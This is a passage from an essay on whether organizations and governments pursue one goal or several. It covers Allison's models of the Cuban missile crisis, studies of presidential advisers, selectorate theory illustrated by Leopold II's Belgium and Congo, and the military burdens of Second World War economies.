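The records suggest that survival depends heavily on other things. Lewis found that agencies were in most danger when their political opponents came to power. New Deal organizations that Congress created by law lasted 37 years on average and the others 23, a difference due more to their founders than to what their staff wanted. James, Petrovsky and colleagues found that British ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, and that agencies that missed their performance targets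 were no more likely to close than others. In *Not With A Bang, But A Whimper*, Meier and Bohte (2003) linked failures in 1,000 Texas school districts to multiple goals and harder tasks. Having several goals may therefore make a public body perform worse, as extra objectives did for French manufacturers. But if poor performance doesn't make closure more likely, as in Britain, it won't eliminate agencies with several goals.

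Some agencies also take risks that an organization devoted to survival would avoid. The US Bureau of Agricultural Economics angered members of Congress with unwelcome forecasts of cotton prices, and offended Southern conservatives with a survey that touched on race in a Mississippi community. The Eisenhower administration abolished the bureau. Its economists may have misjudged the danger, but they could easily have chosen safer subjects. Like airlines, agencies seem to make survival a priority mainly when people see it is at risk.

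Goal displacement therefore looks more like capture and drift than convergence on survival. In the TVA, farm interests won control of one programme while Lilienthal kept control of another. The officials Merton described drifted toward whatever rules they happened to work with. The March of Dimes comes closest to convergence, but even its members could not choose a new cause based only on the wish to keep the foundation open, since volunteers could have collected for cancer or heart disease instead. They had to care about something else as well, even if it was only which cause they would enjoy working for.

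## The Cuban missile crisis: one government or many agencies?

If a government ever acts like one person with one set of aims, the US government should have done so during the Cuban missile crisis. A charity or a minor agency can drift from its purpose for years without being in danger. In October 1962 the government had about two weeks to deal with Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President John F. Kennedy put the odds of disaster at between one in three and even. He closely followed the work of a small group of advisers who met almost every day.

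### Thirteen days

On October 14 an American U-2 spy plane photographed missile sites in western Cuba. Kennedy learned of them on the morning of October 16 and called together a group of about fifteen advisers, known as the Executive Committee, or ExComm. They considered doing nothing, negotiating with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, approaching Fidel Castro in secret, invading Cuba, bombing the sites, or blockading the island. Most of the group, including Kennedy, at first wanted to bomb the sites.

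On October 22 Kennedy announced a blockade on weapons bound for Cuba and demanded that Khrushchev remove the missiles. On October 26 Khrushchev offered to do so if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he also demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey, and a Soviet crew shot down a U-2 over Cuba, killing the pilot. On October 28 Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles. Kennedy had publicly offered not to invade, and his brother Robert, the Attorney General, had privately promised that the United States would remove the Jupiters.

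### Three ways to explain a government

The political scientist Graham Allison made the crisis the standard test of theories about how governments decide. He set out three models in a 1969 article, expanded them in the book *Essence of Decision* (1971) and revised the book with the historian Philip Zelikow in 1999. He compared the models to three ways of explaining a chess game to someone who can see the pieces move but not who moves them.

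Most observers would assume that a government acts like one player trying to win. The rational actor model likewise treats it as a single agent that picks the option whose consequences it ranks highest. The agent can have several goals, but they must be consistent.

Allison compares a government's actions to moves in a chess game. After watching several games, an observer might suspect that separate organizations control the rooks, bishops and pawns, and that each moves its pieces by routine. Allison took much of this organizational model from Cyert and March. A navy or an intelligence agency acts through rehearsed procedures. Leaders can choose among these procedures but can seldom create new ones in a crisis. In 1914, by Allison's account, the Russian tsar could mobilize his whole army or none of it, because the army had no routine for mobilizing only part.

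In the bureaucratic politics model, known for the slogan "where you stand depends on where you sit", government action results from bargaining among officials with different interests and may be something none of them wanted. In a chess game played this way, several players with different aims would bargain over every move, and one might let the team lose a knight because the move makes his own rook more important.

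### Missile sites in plain view

Soviet forces shipped the missiles to Cuba in great secrecy, then left the launch sites uncovered, in a layout that American analysts recognized from sites in the Soviet Union. If the Soviet government was a single rational actor, it must have had a reason for this. Perhaps Khrushchev wanted the Americans to see the missiles, or cared more about speed than secrecy. Allison preferred the explanation that the crews had never needed camouflage at home and built the sites in Cuba the usual way.

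Soviet records and memoirs that came out after the Cold War show that Khrushchev did want to keep the missiles secret until he could announce them himself. The crews' habits were only part of the reason the secrecy failed. Marshal Sergei Biryuzov, the head of the Soviet rocket forces, had visited Cuba and wrongly reported that palm trees would hide the missiles. He may have told Khrushchev what he wanted to hear, but nobody involved seems to have wanted the Americans to find the sites.

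The Soviet evidence also changed the usual account of why Khrushchev sent the missiles. He apparently wanted both to defend Cuba and to reduce the American lead in nuclear weapons. Analysts whom Allison cites had recognised only the second motive. They ruled out the defence of Cuba because a few medium-range missiles would have been enough for that. An analyst who looks for the one goal that best fits an action can easily miss another.

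### Air strike or blockade?

A rational actor could have chosen the blockade because it was firmer than a protest and less dangerous than bombing. It also left Khrushchev to decide whether to risk a clash at sea.

Allison argued that military routines had ruled out the main alternative to a blockade, a "surgical" air strike on the missiles alone. ExComm wanted such a strike, but the Air Force started from an existing plan for a massive attack on Cuba and proposed to bomb airfields, storage depots and artillery as well, in at least 500 sorties. American manuals also classed the missiles as mobile, so planners assumed that some might move before the attack, although moving one took six days. On October 21 General Walter Sweeney told Kennedy that he could promise to destroy no more than 90% of the missiles.

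Allison called that estimate false, but if anything it was probably too optimistic. American photographs never showed more than 33 of the 42 medium-range missiles the Soviet Union had sent, so even a perfect attack on every known missile would have left at least nine. Soviet records also show that about 42,000 Soviet troops were in Cuba, roughly twice the number Allison gave. They had short-range nuclear weapons for use against an invasion, and Washington did not know the warheads had arrived.

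In his bargaining account, Allison credits the blockade largely to a coalition of Robert Kennedy, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara and the President's adviser Theodore Sorensen, and says Robert Kennedy looked for an alternative to bombing from the outset. The President secretly recorded many of the meetings, and the tapes contradict this claim about his brother. On the first day, Robert Kennedy raised the possibility of invading Cuba and of staging an incident to justify it. He turned against a surprise attack later that week.

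The two sides also did not divide by department. The Secretary of Defense led the case for the blockade, while Allison lists Secretary of State Dean Rusk among the supporters of an air strike. The heads of the armed services, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, did press for bombing and invasion, consistent with the slogan. Kennedy heard them out on October 19 but chose the blockade.

### The Navy, the CIA and the Air Force

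The Navy had a detailed plan for stopping ships, but Kennedy wanted to slow the encounters to give Khrushchev time to think. According to his aides' memoirs, Kennedy ordered the Navy to move the blockade closer to Cuba. Allison calculated from the position of one boarding that the Navy had stayed on its original line, up to 500 miles out. He suspected that the Navy's resistance had forced Kennedy to let some Soviet ships through. McNamara argued heatedly with Admiral George Anderson, the head of the Navy, about how the Navy would intercept the first ship. Anderson reportedly waved the regulations at him and suggested that he go back to his office.

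The recordings suggest that Kennedy had more control than this. He let a Soviet tanker through on October 25 to give Khrushchev more time. The first ship the Navy boarded was a Soviet-chartered Lebanese freighter, which was less provocative than boarding a Soviet ship. Soviet records also contradict the famous story that Soviet ships stopped just short of the American line on October 24. Khrushchev had already ordered most of the ships carrying weapons to turn back, and the nearest one carrying missiles was hundreds of miles away.

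Neither leader could control everything his forces did. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down the U-2 without permission from Moscow. On the same day, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Both incidents are good examples of the organizational model, but the danger came from poor information and slow communications, and there is no sign that the crews wanted a war.

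The delay in finding the missiles is better evidence that agencies had aims of their own. On October 4 a committee decided to send a U-2 over western Cuba, but the flight that found the missiles took place ten days later. The State Department wanted a less risky method, and bad weather caused part of the delay. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Air Force both wanted to know what was in Cuba, but each also wanted to be the one to find out, and they spent days arguing over whose pilots should fly. This argument was part of a longer dispute over who controlled the U-2s.

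### The missiles in Turkey

Research since 1969 has found no order from Kennedy to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey before the crisis, although Allison wrote that year that he had given one. In August 1962 Kennedy only asked what could be done to remove them, and on the first day of the crisis an aide had to remind him that the United States had missiles there. If he had ordered their removal, their presence in October would have been a striking case of officials ignoring a president, perhaps because diplomats did not want to offend Turkey.

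Allison's rational actor account also explains why Kennedy supposedly refused to trade the Jupiters for the missiles in Cuba, a trade he secretly made. A concession might have encouraged Khrushchev to ask for more and made European allies doubt American promises. On the recordings from October 27, Kennedy argues against most of his advisers that the rest of the world would think the trade fair. That evening, he and a few of them agreed that Robert Kennedy should tell the Soviet ambassador that the Jupiters would be gone within months, as long as Moscow kept the promise secret. The rest of ExComm did not know. The 15 missiles left Turkey by April 1963.

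So the rational actor model can explain either decision. Refusing the trade protected the alliance, and making it reduced the risk of war.

### The President's ear

Kennedy could make this deal without involving most of his government, which suggests that he was much more than one bargainer among many. Krasner argued for this view of presidents in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972), when the deal was still secret. He wrote that the most important channel for getting action in the government "is the President's ear", and that the President largely decides who whispers in it. Kennedy had dismissed senior CIA officials after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, so his advisers knew that he could remove them.

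Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, examined the internal logic of all three models and concluded that they "require substantial reformulation". One problem is that a government can have many officials without much conflict over goals. If the President chooses advisers who share his aims, their departments matter less, and they may argue only about how to achieve what he wants. Routines do not necessarily make behaviour rigid either. A chess program follows fixed rules, but it can respond to millions of positions and beat the people who wrote it.

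The bureaucratic politics model is also hard to prove wrong if we infer officials' interests from their recommendations. Schub (2022), in *Informing the Leader*, gives the example of Hillary Clinton, who often favoured force as Secretary of State. Other scholars attributed this to competing interests within her department, but with enough competing interests the model could explain any recommendation. Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, concluded that the 1999 edition of Allison's book did not explain the crisis and left some of the first edition's conceptual problems unsolved.

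### Different aims or different estimates?

Advisers can disagree about what to do even when they want the same things. Suppose that three officials are choosing between an air strike and a blockade, and each tries to minimize

expected loss = chance that the missiles stay + chance of war × cost of war

where a cost of 1 is as bad as leaving the missiles in Cuba. They all think that a blockade has a 40% chance of leaving the missiles in place and a 1% chance of causing a war. They also agree that an air strike has a 10% chance of leaving some missiles, but not on how likely it is to start a war.

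| Official | Cost of war | Chance that a strike causes war | Loss from strike | Loss from blockade | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 100 | 1% | 1.1 | 1.4 | Strike |
| Baker | 100 | 5% | 5.1 | 1.4 | Blockade |
| Clark | 5 | 5% | 0.35 | 0.45 | Strike |

Adams and Baker have the same values and disagree only about how the Soviet Union would respond, so better evidence on that question should lead them to agree. Baker and Clark agree on the facts, so no intelligence report will settle their argument. Adams and Clark are on the same side for different reasons, and a record of who voted for the strike would not show that difference.

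Much of ExComm's debate was the kind Adams and Baker might have. Its members argued about whether bombs would destroy every missile and whether Khrushchev would respond by seizing West Berlin. But they also differed over aims. Robert Kennedy came to think that a surprise attack would be wrong even if it worked. The Joint Chiefs saw a chance to get rid of Castro as well as the missiles. Air Force chief Curtis LeMay still wanted to attack after Khrushchev had agreed to withdraw. This suggests that the missiles were not his only concern, although he may also have expected Khrushchev to cheat.

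The President himself wanted to remove the missiles, avoid a nuclear war and keep the trust of his allies. He had also publicly promised to act if offensive missiles appeared in Cuba, and congressional elections were weeks away. His close control made the government's actions more consistent, but the government still had more than one aim.

### What departments tell presidents

One crisis cannot show whether departments usually push for their own policies. Schub studied 61 occasions between the 1950s and 1970s when a US president considered using force, including the missile crisis. He collected 5,404 statements that 176 people made to presidents in meetings and memos. He classified a sample of 475 texts by hand as dealing with either an adversary's military strength or its politics, such as its leader's support at home and willingness to fight. He then used these texts to train a computer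 program to classify the rest, and it was 88% accurate in tests.

The State Department talked more about politics than the other agencies did. On a scale from 0 (all military) to 1 (all political), the average score was 0.55. Within the same crisis, State scored 0.09 higher than the other agencies and 0.16 higher than the Defense Department and the Joint Chiefs. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, Defense officials and the Joint Chiefs averaged 0.35 and State scored 0.89. Defense officials compared air strikes with mining North Korean harbours, while State officials considered how the Soviet Union and North Korea would react.

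State also expressed more doubt than other agencies. Schub counted words such as "possibility" and "unpredictable", which made up 5.6% of State's words and 5.0% of other agencies'. State's share was 12% higher, with a margin of error of 11 percentage points. The gap almost disappeared when both discussed purely military matters, so the main reason for it seems to be that an enemy's politics are harder to observe than its tanks.

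But State was not consistently more peaceful. Civilian officials at Defense took the more aggressive position in 18 crises, those at State did in 15, and their positions were similar in the other 28. Individuals also changed sides. In 1969, Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird supported bombing Cambodia and Secretary of State William Rogers opposed it. Three years later, Laird opposed using B-52 bombers around Hanoi and Haiphong, while Rogers accepted their use.

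These numbers are evidence against a strong version of the slogan but not a weak one. Even if Defense were the more aggressive side in two thirds of all disagreements, a sample of 33 would show it as more aggressive in 18 or fewer about one time in ten. The comparison also leaves out military officers, who were the most consistent advocates of force in the missile crisis. Presidents choose their secretaries, so the two may agree because the President picked people who agreed with him.

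Schub thinks departments may push harder for their own interests outside crises or when the President is not involved. The evidence on advisers' preferences is not settled either. *The Role of Advisors* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2025), a chapter Schub co-wrote, lists organizational affiliation, along with ideology and social environment, among the influences on the policies advisers promote.

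### Why leaders shut advisers out

If departments know different things, a leader who ignores one loses information that the others can't easily replace. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, President George W. Bush sidelined the State Department, the agency best placed to judge how Iraqis would respond. Schub reports that when Bush saw how people in Basra reacted to the troops, he asked, "why aren’t they cheering?" More argument between departments might have made his government look less united, but it could also have made it better at achieving his goals.

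Jost (2024), in *Bureaucracies at War*, argues that leaders often have a reason to accept worse advice. The institutions that give leaders the best information also give officials more power to punish those leaders. A leader who fears his own officials may therefore keep them weak and start a war he would have avoided with better information. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, set up military outposts on the disputed border with China partly because he thought China was unlikely to retaliate. China attacked on October 20, 1962, while Kennedy's advisers were debating what to do about Cuba.

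Jost's argument makes it harder to tell competing aims from error. A leader who wants to win may simply misjudge his enemy, or he may misjudge it because he also wants to protect himself from the officials who know better.

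## Leopold II in Belgium and the Congo: why rulers must pay their supporters

Unlike Kennedy and Nehru, Leopold II of Belgium also ruled a state without a parliament or an electorate, so his case helps test whether such a leader can make a whole state pursue whatever he wants. He was the constitutional king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909, and from 1885 to 1908 he also personally owned the Congo Free State, a vast territory in central Africa. He supported laws to protect child workers in Belgium, while his agents and soldiers in the Congo maimed and killed people, including children, to make villages deliver rubber.

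In *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, Bueno de Mesquita (2007) calls Leopold's rule of Belgium and the Congo a "nearly-perfect natural experiment" because the same man, with the same character and upbringing, ruled both. He uses it to illustrate selectorate theory, which he set out with Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). According to the theory, a ruler's policies depend mainly on how many people he has to keep happy.

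### Who keeps a ruler in power

The selectorate (S) is everyone who has a formal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition (W) is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. Modern democracies have a large selectorate and a fairly large winning coalition. In a military junta, both are small. A dictatorship with rigged elections has a large selectorate, because everyone votes, but a small winning coalition, because the leader needs the support of only a few generals and party bosses. In a talk for Harvard Growth Lab's *#DevTalks*, the theorists apply the same terms to companies, describing shareholders as a selectorate because they can vote on who runs the firm.

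A leader can reward his supporters with private goods, such as money, jobs and permission to steal, or with public goods, such as roads and national security, which benefit everyone. Private goods are a cheap way to please ten people but become expensive when he has to please a million.

Supporters who change sides also risk being left out of the new coalition. A rival who needs their help can promise them a fortune, but once in office he can replace them with people he trusts more. The smaller the winning coalition is compared with the selectorate, the more replacements he has to choose from, so supporters become more loyal as W/S falls.

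Suppose a kingdom has a revenue of 1,000 gold coins a year and a selectorate of 1,000 people. Spending 100 coins on roads gives everyone a benefit worth one coin. If the king needs only 10 supporters, he does better to give them the 100 coins, because each gets 10. If he needs 500, each would get only a fifth of a coin, so they would rather have the roads.

The king also has to decide how much to spend. To win power, a rival can promise to spend the whole revenue in his first year. After that he will govern like any other king, and each person who backed him has a W/S chance of still being in his coalition. Suppose that supporters look two years ahead. With a coalition of 10, the rival offers each of them 100 coins in the first year and a 1% chance of the usual payment in the second. The king can keep his supporters if

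2 × payment = 100 + 0.01 × payment

so he must pay each of them about 50 coins a year. This costs him about 500 coins, and he keeps the rest.

With a coalition of 500, the rival promises to spend all 1,000 coins on roads, which would be worth 10 coins to each supporter. In the second year, a supporter will enjoy the roads whether or not he is still in the coalition, so he risks nothing by changing sides. The king has to match the rival's offer, so he keeps nothing.

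| Winning coalition | What the king buys | Yearly value to each supporter | Yearly value to everyone else | What the king keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Gifts | About 50 | 0 | About 500 |
| 100 | Gifts | About 5 | 0 | About 470 |
| 500 | Roads | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The king must also pay his supporters more if the selectorate is smaller. If it had only 20 members, a person who joined the rival would have an even chance of staying in the rival's coalition, and the king would have to pay each of his 10 supporters 67 coins instead of 50. So a dictator can gain by giving everyone a vote that hardly counts, because it makes his supporters easier to replace.

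Supporters do worst in the coalition of 100. They would gain from a purge if they survived it, but also from letting many more people in. For this reason, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, expect countries with medium-sized coalitions to be unstable. Leaders always prefer a small coalition and a large selectorate, while people outside the coalition want a large one.

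### One king, two countries

Early in Leopold's reign, only 137,000 of Belgium's nearly six million people (about 2%) could vote, but Belgium was still more democratic than the average European state for most of his reign. In 1886 Leopold backed a large programme of roads and railways to reduce unemployment. Three years later he supported a law that banned employing children under twelve and limited older children to a twelve-hour day. Bueno de Mesquita sees these policies as public goods for a large coalition, whatever Leopold personally thought of them.

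The Belgian side of the comparison is weaker than it looks. Leopold inherited his throne and no election could remove him, so it is not obvious whose support he needed to keep it. He twice forced out cabinets whose policies he disliked. Ministers and members of parliament did need votes, and the reforms may reflect their incentives more than his.

In the Congo, Leopold had no parliament. Bueno de Mesquita describes Leopold's coalition there as little more than the armed men he hired. Because Leopold chose the Congo's institutions himself, Bueno de Mesquita thinks Leopold's conduct there is clearer evidence of what he wanted than his conduct in Belgium.

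### Rubber, bonuses and severed hands

Leopold wanted money from the Congo. In 1891 and 1892 he declared all its land and raw materials the property of his state. Pneumatic tires had just created a huge demand for rubber, which grew wild in the northern forests. He had too few officials to collect it, so he gave private companies the sole right to exploit large areas. He held a majority stake in the two largest rubber companies, Abir and Anversoise, whose operations Lowes and Montero describe in *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*.

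Each company set up collecting posts with one or two European agents, whose pay rose with the amount of rubber they delivered. An agent counted the men in the surrounding villages and required each of them to bring in about 4 kg of dried rubber every two weeks. Around Baringa, in Abir's territory, gathering that much took about ten days of every fourteen. The agent had between 25 and 80 sentries with rifles at his post, and another 65 to 100 with simpler guns in the villages. The companies recruited sentries from other parts of the Congo because outsiders were more willing to use violence against the villagers.

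Sentries whipped, imprisoned or killed men who missed their quota, or held their families hostage. They also jailed chiefs whose villages fell short, including 44 around a single post in July 1902. If villagers resisted, the sentries could call on the Force Publique, Leopold's colonial army. Its men had low salaries and earned much of their income from commissions on what they collected.

Leopold's aim became narrower at each level below him. He wanted profit, the agent wanted a bonus for rubber, and the soldier wanted his commission and an early discharge. Officers worried that soldiers would waste ammunition, so they demanded a human hand for every bullet fired, as proof that it had killed someone. The soldiers smoked the hands to preserve them until an officer could count them. One soldier told a Danish missionary, whom Bueno de Mesquita quotes, that the commissioner had promised to shorten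 their service if they brought in plenty of hands. Since a hand from a living person counted as much as one from a dead rebel, soldiers mutilated people indiscriminately to raise their totals.

The care worker in Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory responds to a bonus by neglecting the work that her employer can't measure. Soldiers in the Congo also fabricated the measure itself, by cutting off hands to present as evidence of their work. The hands were of no use to Leopold, and the mutilations destroyed some of the labour he depended on.

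The men in charge of the system had little reason to look closely. The British consul Roger Casement travelled through the rubber districts in 1903 to investigate reports of atrocities. In the text of his report published by One More Voice, an officer at first tells him that the alleged mutilations are impossible. Casement met a boy of no more than twelve who had lost his right hand and said government soldiers had cut it off. Elsewhere he questioned a company sentry about another missing hand. The sentry agreed that the town was his post but said he knew nothing about the hand and suggested that the sentry before him might have done it. In testimony from the report, reprinted by *On The Shoulders Of Giants*, villagers said the white men at the posts sometimes did not know what the soldiers did, but had sent the soldiers to punish them for bringing too little rubber.

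Ignorance therefore explains some of what happened, but not the system as a whole. Lowes and Montero conclude that Leopold's government objected to the violence in principle while allowing and encouraging it in practice. Historians they cite estimate that about 10 million people, roughly half the population, died between 1880 and 1920. The figure is rough because nobody had counted the population beforehand. Many died of famine and disease, since men who spent most of their time in the forest could not tend their fields.

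Abir had a 30-year contract and Anversoise had a 50-year one, but the rubber vines in the region were almost exhausted by 1905, and both companies left the following year. In *The end of red rubber*, Harms links the pace of depletion to whether an area was open to free trade or belonged to a concession. An agent who earned a bonus on this year's rubber had no reason to preserve vines for his successor. Leopold may not have minded, because rubber from Asian plantations would soon push down the price, but if he wanted decades of income, his payment system worked against him.

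His control was also much weaker in some places than in others. *The Blurred Lines of Legality*, a study of customs and smuggling in the distant M'Bomu region, describes an administration with too few people and too little money to exploit its territory. Leopold got results mainly where he gave other people a share of the profits. The Congo Free State's leadership came close to having a single purpose, but it relied on thousands of people who cared about their own pay and safety.

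### Why not appoint better deputies?

Even an abler ruler might not want deputies who could solve these problems by finding out what was going on. In "Dictators and Their Viziers" (2011), the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explain that a deputy who is good at judging the strength of a dictator's enemies is also good at judging when to join them.

Suppose a vizier earns 10 gold coins a year by serving the dictator, and a plotter offers him 30 to change sides. The plotter has a 20% chance of being strong enough to win. If he loses, the dictator will execute the vizier, which the vizier considers as bad as losing 50 coins. A vizier who can't tell a strong plotter from a weak one expects 0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 50 = −34 coins from treason, so he stays loyal. A more perceptive vizier waits for a strong plotter and then changes sides. The dictator would have to pay 30 coins instead of 10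 to keep him, and might well prefer a less perceptive vizier.

In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), a co-author of the paper calls it a "toy model", useful for showing how something works but not for precise forecasts. In a later model by Egorov and Sonin, the problem can reinforce itself. A dictator who represses his opponents is less likely to fall but has more to lose if he does, so he cares more about loyalty and less about competence, and makes worse decisions. The paper cites Mao's Great Leap Forward as a disaster that better-informed subordinates had no chance to prevent.

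Capable subordinates can endanger a ruler without committing treason. Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, argues that dictators prefer mediocre deputies because a capable minister may find work with the next ruler and so has less reason to protect the present one. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* argues similarly that a competent army may stand aside during an uprising because it often survives a change of regime intact. Dictators will trust such an army only when the rebels threaten everyone in the regime, including the officers.

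The king in the gold-coin kingdom only had to pay his supporters. These models also account for a real ruler's need for supporters to help run the state, the most capable of whom may also be the most dangerous to him. Even Stalin, who could have any of his ministers shot, relied on ministries for information, and in Nazi Germany rival offices competed for Hitler's approval.

Leopold himself is not a good example of the trade-off. Company agents on the upper Congo could cheat him, but they were so far away that they could hardly replace him as king, so Leopold had no need to hire incompetent ones. The distance also made them very hard to supervise.

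### Was it the size of the coalition?

Belgium and the Congo differed in much more than the size of Leopold's coalition. Most obviously, the Congolese were colonial subjects whom many Europeans regarded as inferior. Bueno de Mesquita responds to this objection by comparing Leopold with Mobutu Sese Seko, the Congolese general who took power in 1965 and ruled for 32 years, also with a small coalition. Mobutu stole huge sums in foreign aid while his people stayed poor, and by Bueno de Mesquita's account he was responsible for hundreds of thousands of deaths. So a ruler doesn't have to be a foreign racist to plunder the Congo. But we can't tell from this comparison how much racism contributed to Leopold's rule, which killed far more people.

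Neighbouring colonies raise a harder problem. By 1900, all three zones of the Congo basin rainforest had some version of Leopold's system, according to African Business' *Book review* (2020) of Robert Harms's *Land of Tears*. Lowes and Montero list concession companies in French and British colonies, although France and Britain had elected parliaments and far more voters than Belgium. Bueno de Mesquita argues that home governments restrained other colonists at least modestly, and that atrocities elsewhere in Africa were not on the same scale.

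The violence continued after the Belgian state took over the Congo in 1908. *After Red Rubber* documents company violence and ruthless military repression in one forest district from then until 1914. The Congo's new government had a large winning coalition, but no Congolese person could vote for that government or hope to join its coalition. Large coalitions seem to protect mainly people who live under the same government and have some chance of a say in it.

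A comparison within the Congo avoids many of these difficulties. The borders of the Abir and Anversoise concessions followed river basins that Europeans had barely explored, so villages just inside and just outside them were much alike before the companies arrived. Inside, the companies killed or replaced chiefs who would not enforce the quotas, so a chief's position depended on the company instead of on his village. Lowes and Montero surveyed 520 people in the town of Gemena about the villages their families came from. Chiefs of villages inside the old concessions were 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected. They also did less to maintain roads and schools and to settle disputes.

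Selectorate theory would predict this for a chief who doesn't need his villagers' support. But the concessions also brought terror and hunger, and the study can't separate the effects of that suffering from the effects of changing how chiefs gained power. People from the former concessions were more trusting and more willing to share money, perhaps because they had learned to rely on one another instead of on their chiefs.

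### Tests across many countries

*The Logic of Political Survival* tested the theory on data from many countries, and the results looked very strong for a few years. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone, 2008) then showed that a statistical error affected much of the evidence.

The book had to separate the effect of a large coalition from that of democracy in general, which is difficult because the two usually go together. If people live longer in countries with large coalitions, the cause may be coalition size or something else about democracy, such as a free press. The book's calculations used only the part of each country's democracy score that S and W could not predict, so any effect W shared with democracy was attributed to W. The estimated effect of W was therefore the same as if the calculation had ignored democracy.

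When Clarke and Stone put the real scores back, 33 of 70 results either lost statistical significance or reversed direction. The book's estimate that the largest coalitions added 13.5 years to life expectancy was more than four times too high. Government spending now fell as coalition size grew, although the theory predicted that it would rise. The theorists replied privately that democracy is partly a result of coalition size. If so, controlling for democracy could hide some of the effect of coalition size, but the book had claimed that coalition size mattered even apart from democracy.

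Clarke and Stone allowed that the theory might still be right and the data at fault. The book's measure of W had only five possible values, and its measure of S had three. Gallagher and Hanson (2015), in *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, thought the problem went beyond the data, because many dictatorships have no effective rules for replacing a leader, which makes it unclear who belongs to the selectorate or the winning coalition. They called the theory "a blunt instrument" for understanding such regimes. Leopold's Congo illustrates the difficulty. If the Force Publique was his coalition, his rule should have ended because he lost its support, but he lost the territory because foreign governments and the Belgian parliament pressured him.

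Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, who helped develop the theory, have since built a better measure of coalition size from the Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project, which collects expert ratings of countries' political institutions. *A new indicator of coalition size* (2022) compares it with eight common measures of regime type on 30 measures of government policy. The new indicator generally explained policy better, even among non-democracies alone. This answers much of the complaint about crude data, but the indicator doesn't identify who is in a particular dictator's coalition.

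*Behind the Throne* (Knutsen, Dahlum and colleagues, 2025) takes a more direct approach, drawing on about 1,000 experts to identify the groups whose loss of support would endanger each of some 2,000 regimes since 1789. The size of these groups varied widely among autocracies, and differences in formal institutions explained only part of this. So a measure of coalition size based on institutions can be badly wrong for a particular dictatorship.

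*Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival* (Kiflemariam and Knutsen, 2026) uses the same data and reports that regimes with larger and more varied support last longer. An otherwise average regime has about a 10% chance of collapsing in a given year if it depends on one social group, and a chance below 4% if it depends on ten or more. Larger coalitions reduced the risk of a popular uprising but not of a coup.

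In selectorate theory, rulers with small coalitions have the easiest time staying in office. A dictator may be safer with a small coalition even if his regime is more fragile, because a regime can outlast its leaders, as democracies do whenever a government loses an election. This distinction does less to reconcile the two claims where the ruler and the regime are hard to tell apart, as in many military dictatorships.

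Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also studied how leaders respond to the risk of being overthrown. Leaders tended to widen their coalitions when a revolt was the main risk and to narrow them when a coup was. The estimated risks predicted these changes at least as well as actual revolts and coups did, which suggests that leaders act before a revolt or coup happens. When both risks were high, institutions became volatile and the direction of change was hard to predict.

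### A ruler with one goal and a state with several

Selectorate theory assumes that every leader wants first to stay in office and then to control as much revenue as possible. Such a leader is close to the single-minded agent that some AI researchers expect. But his state still serves several groups, because he can stay in office only by giving his supporters what they want. In the gold-coin kingdom, both kings want the same thing, but one pays ten courtiers and the other builds roads for everybody. An observer who judged them by their budgets would think they had very different values.

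A leader's values show more clearly in how he spends the money he doesn't need to pay his supporters. Bueno de Mesquita notes that some autocrats have used it to help the public, as Lee Kuan Yew did in Singapore, while Mao seems to have wanted to help the poor but caused enormous hardship. Others steal it. Leopold, whom Bueno de Mesquita calls "the Builder King" in *Dateline Congo*, put much of his Congo fortune into palaces and monuments in Belgium.

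Leopold's loss of the Congo also casts doubt on whether survival always came first. The campaigner Edmund Morel concluded from shipping records that the Congo ran on slave labour, because great wealth was arriving in Belgium and little but weapons was going back. The scandal that followed was one reason Leopold lost the territory. A ruler who cared above all about keeping it could have demanded less rubber and restrained his soldiers once the first reports appeared. Leopold may have underestimated the campaign against him, or thought that he would lose the Congo anyway and should take what he could first. Or he may have wanted the money enough to risk losing the territory.

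## War economies of 1939 to 1945: states organized around victory

Leopold had to pay or terrorize people in the Congo to make them serve a goal that was only his. The governments that fought the Second World War had a goal most of their citizens shared, because almost everyone stood to lose from defeat. They also had far more power over factories, prices and jobs than in peacetime. If large states can pursue a single goal, we would expect them to have done so between 1939 and 1945.

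### How much of each economy the war took

*The economics of World War II* (Harrison, 1998) compares the great powers by their military burden, which is military spending as a percentage of national income (roughly the value of everything a country produces in a year). Britain's national income figure leaves out production that only replaced worn-out equipment, so its burden is slightly too high compared with the others. The Soviet figure uses prewar prices. Soviet weapons became cheaper during the war and food became more expensive, so wartime prices would make the burden look far too small.

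| Country | Peak military burden | Year | Left for everything else before the war ($ billion) | Left at the peak ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 45% | 1944 | 860 | 820 |
| Britain | 55% | 1943 | 240 | 160 |
| Germany | 70% | 1943 | 300 | 130 |
| Soviet Union | 61% | 1942 | 350 | 110 |

The figures in the last two columns are rough because they are Harrison's estimates of total output, in 1990 dollars, multiplied by the share the military did not take. The earlier figure is for 1939, or 1940 for the Soviet Union. Harrison thinks the military's share in Germany probably reached three quarters in 1944, just before the economy collapsed.

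American output almost doubled between 1938 and 1944, so the United States fought the war mostly with additional production. The amount the Soviet Union had left for purposes other than the war fell by more than two-thirds, partly because Germany had occupied so much of its territory. Germans were better off than the table suggests, because their government took 30 to 40% of what France, the Netherlands and Norway produced.

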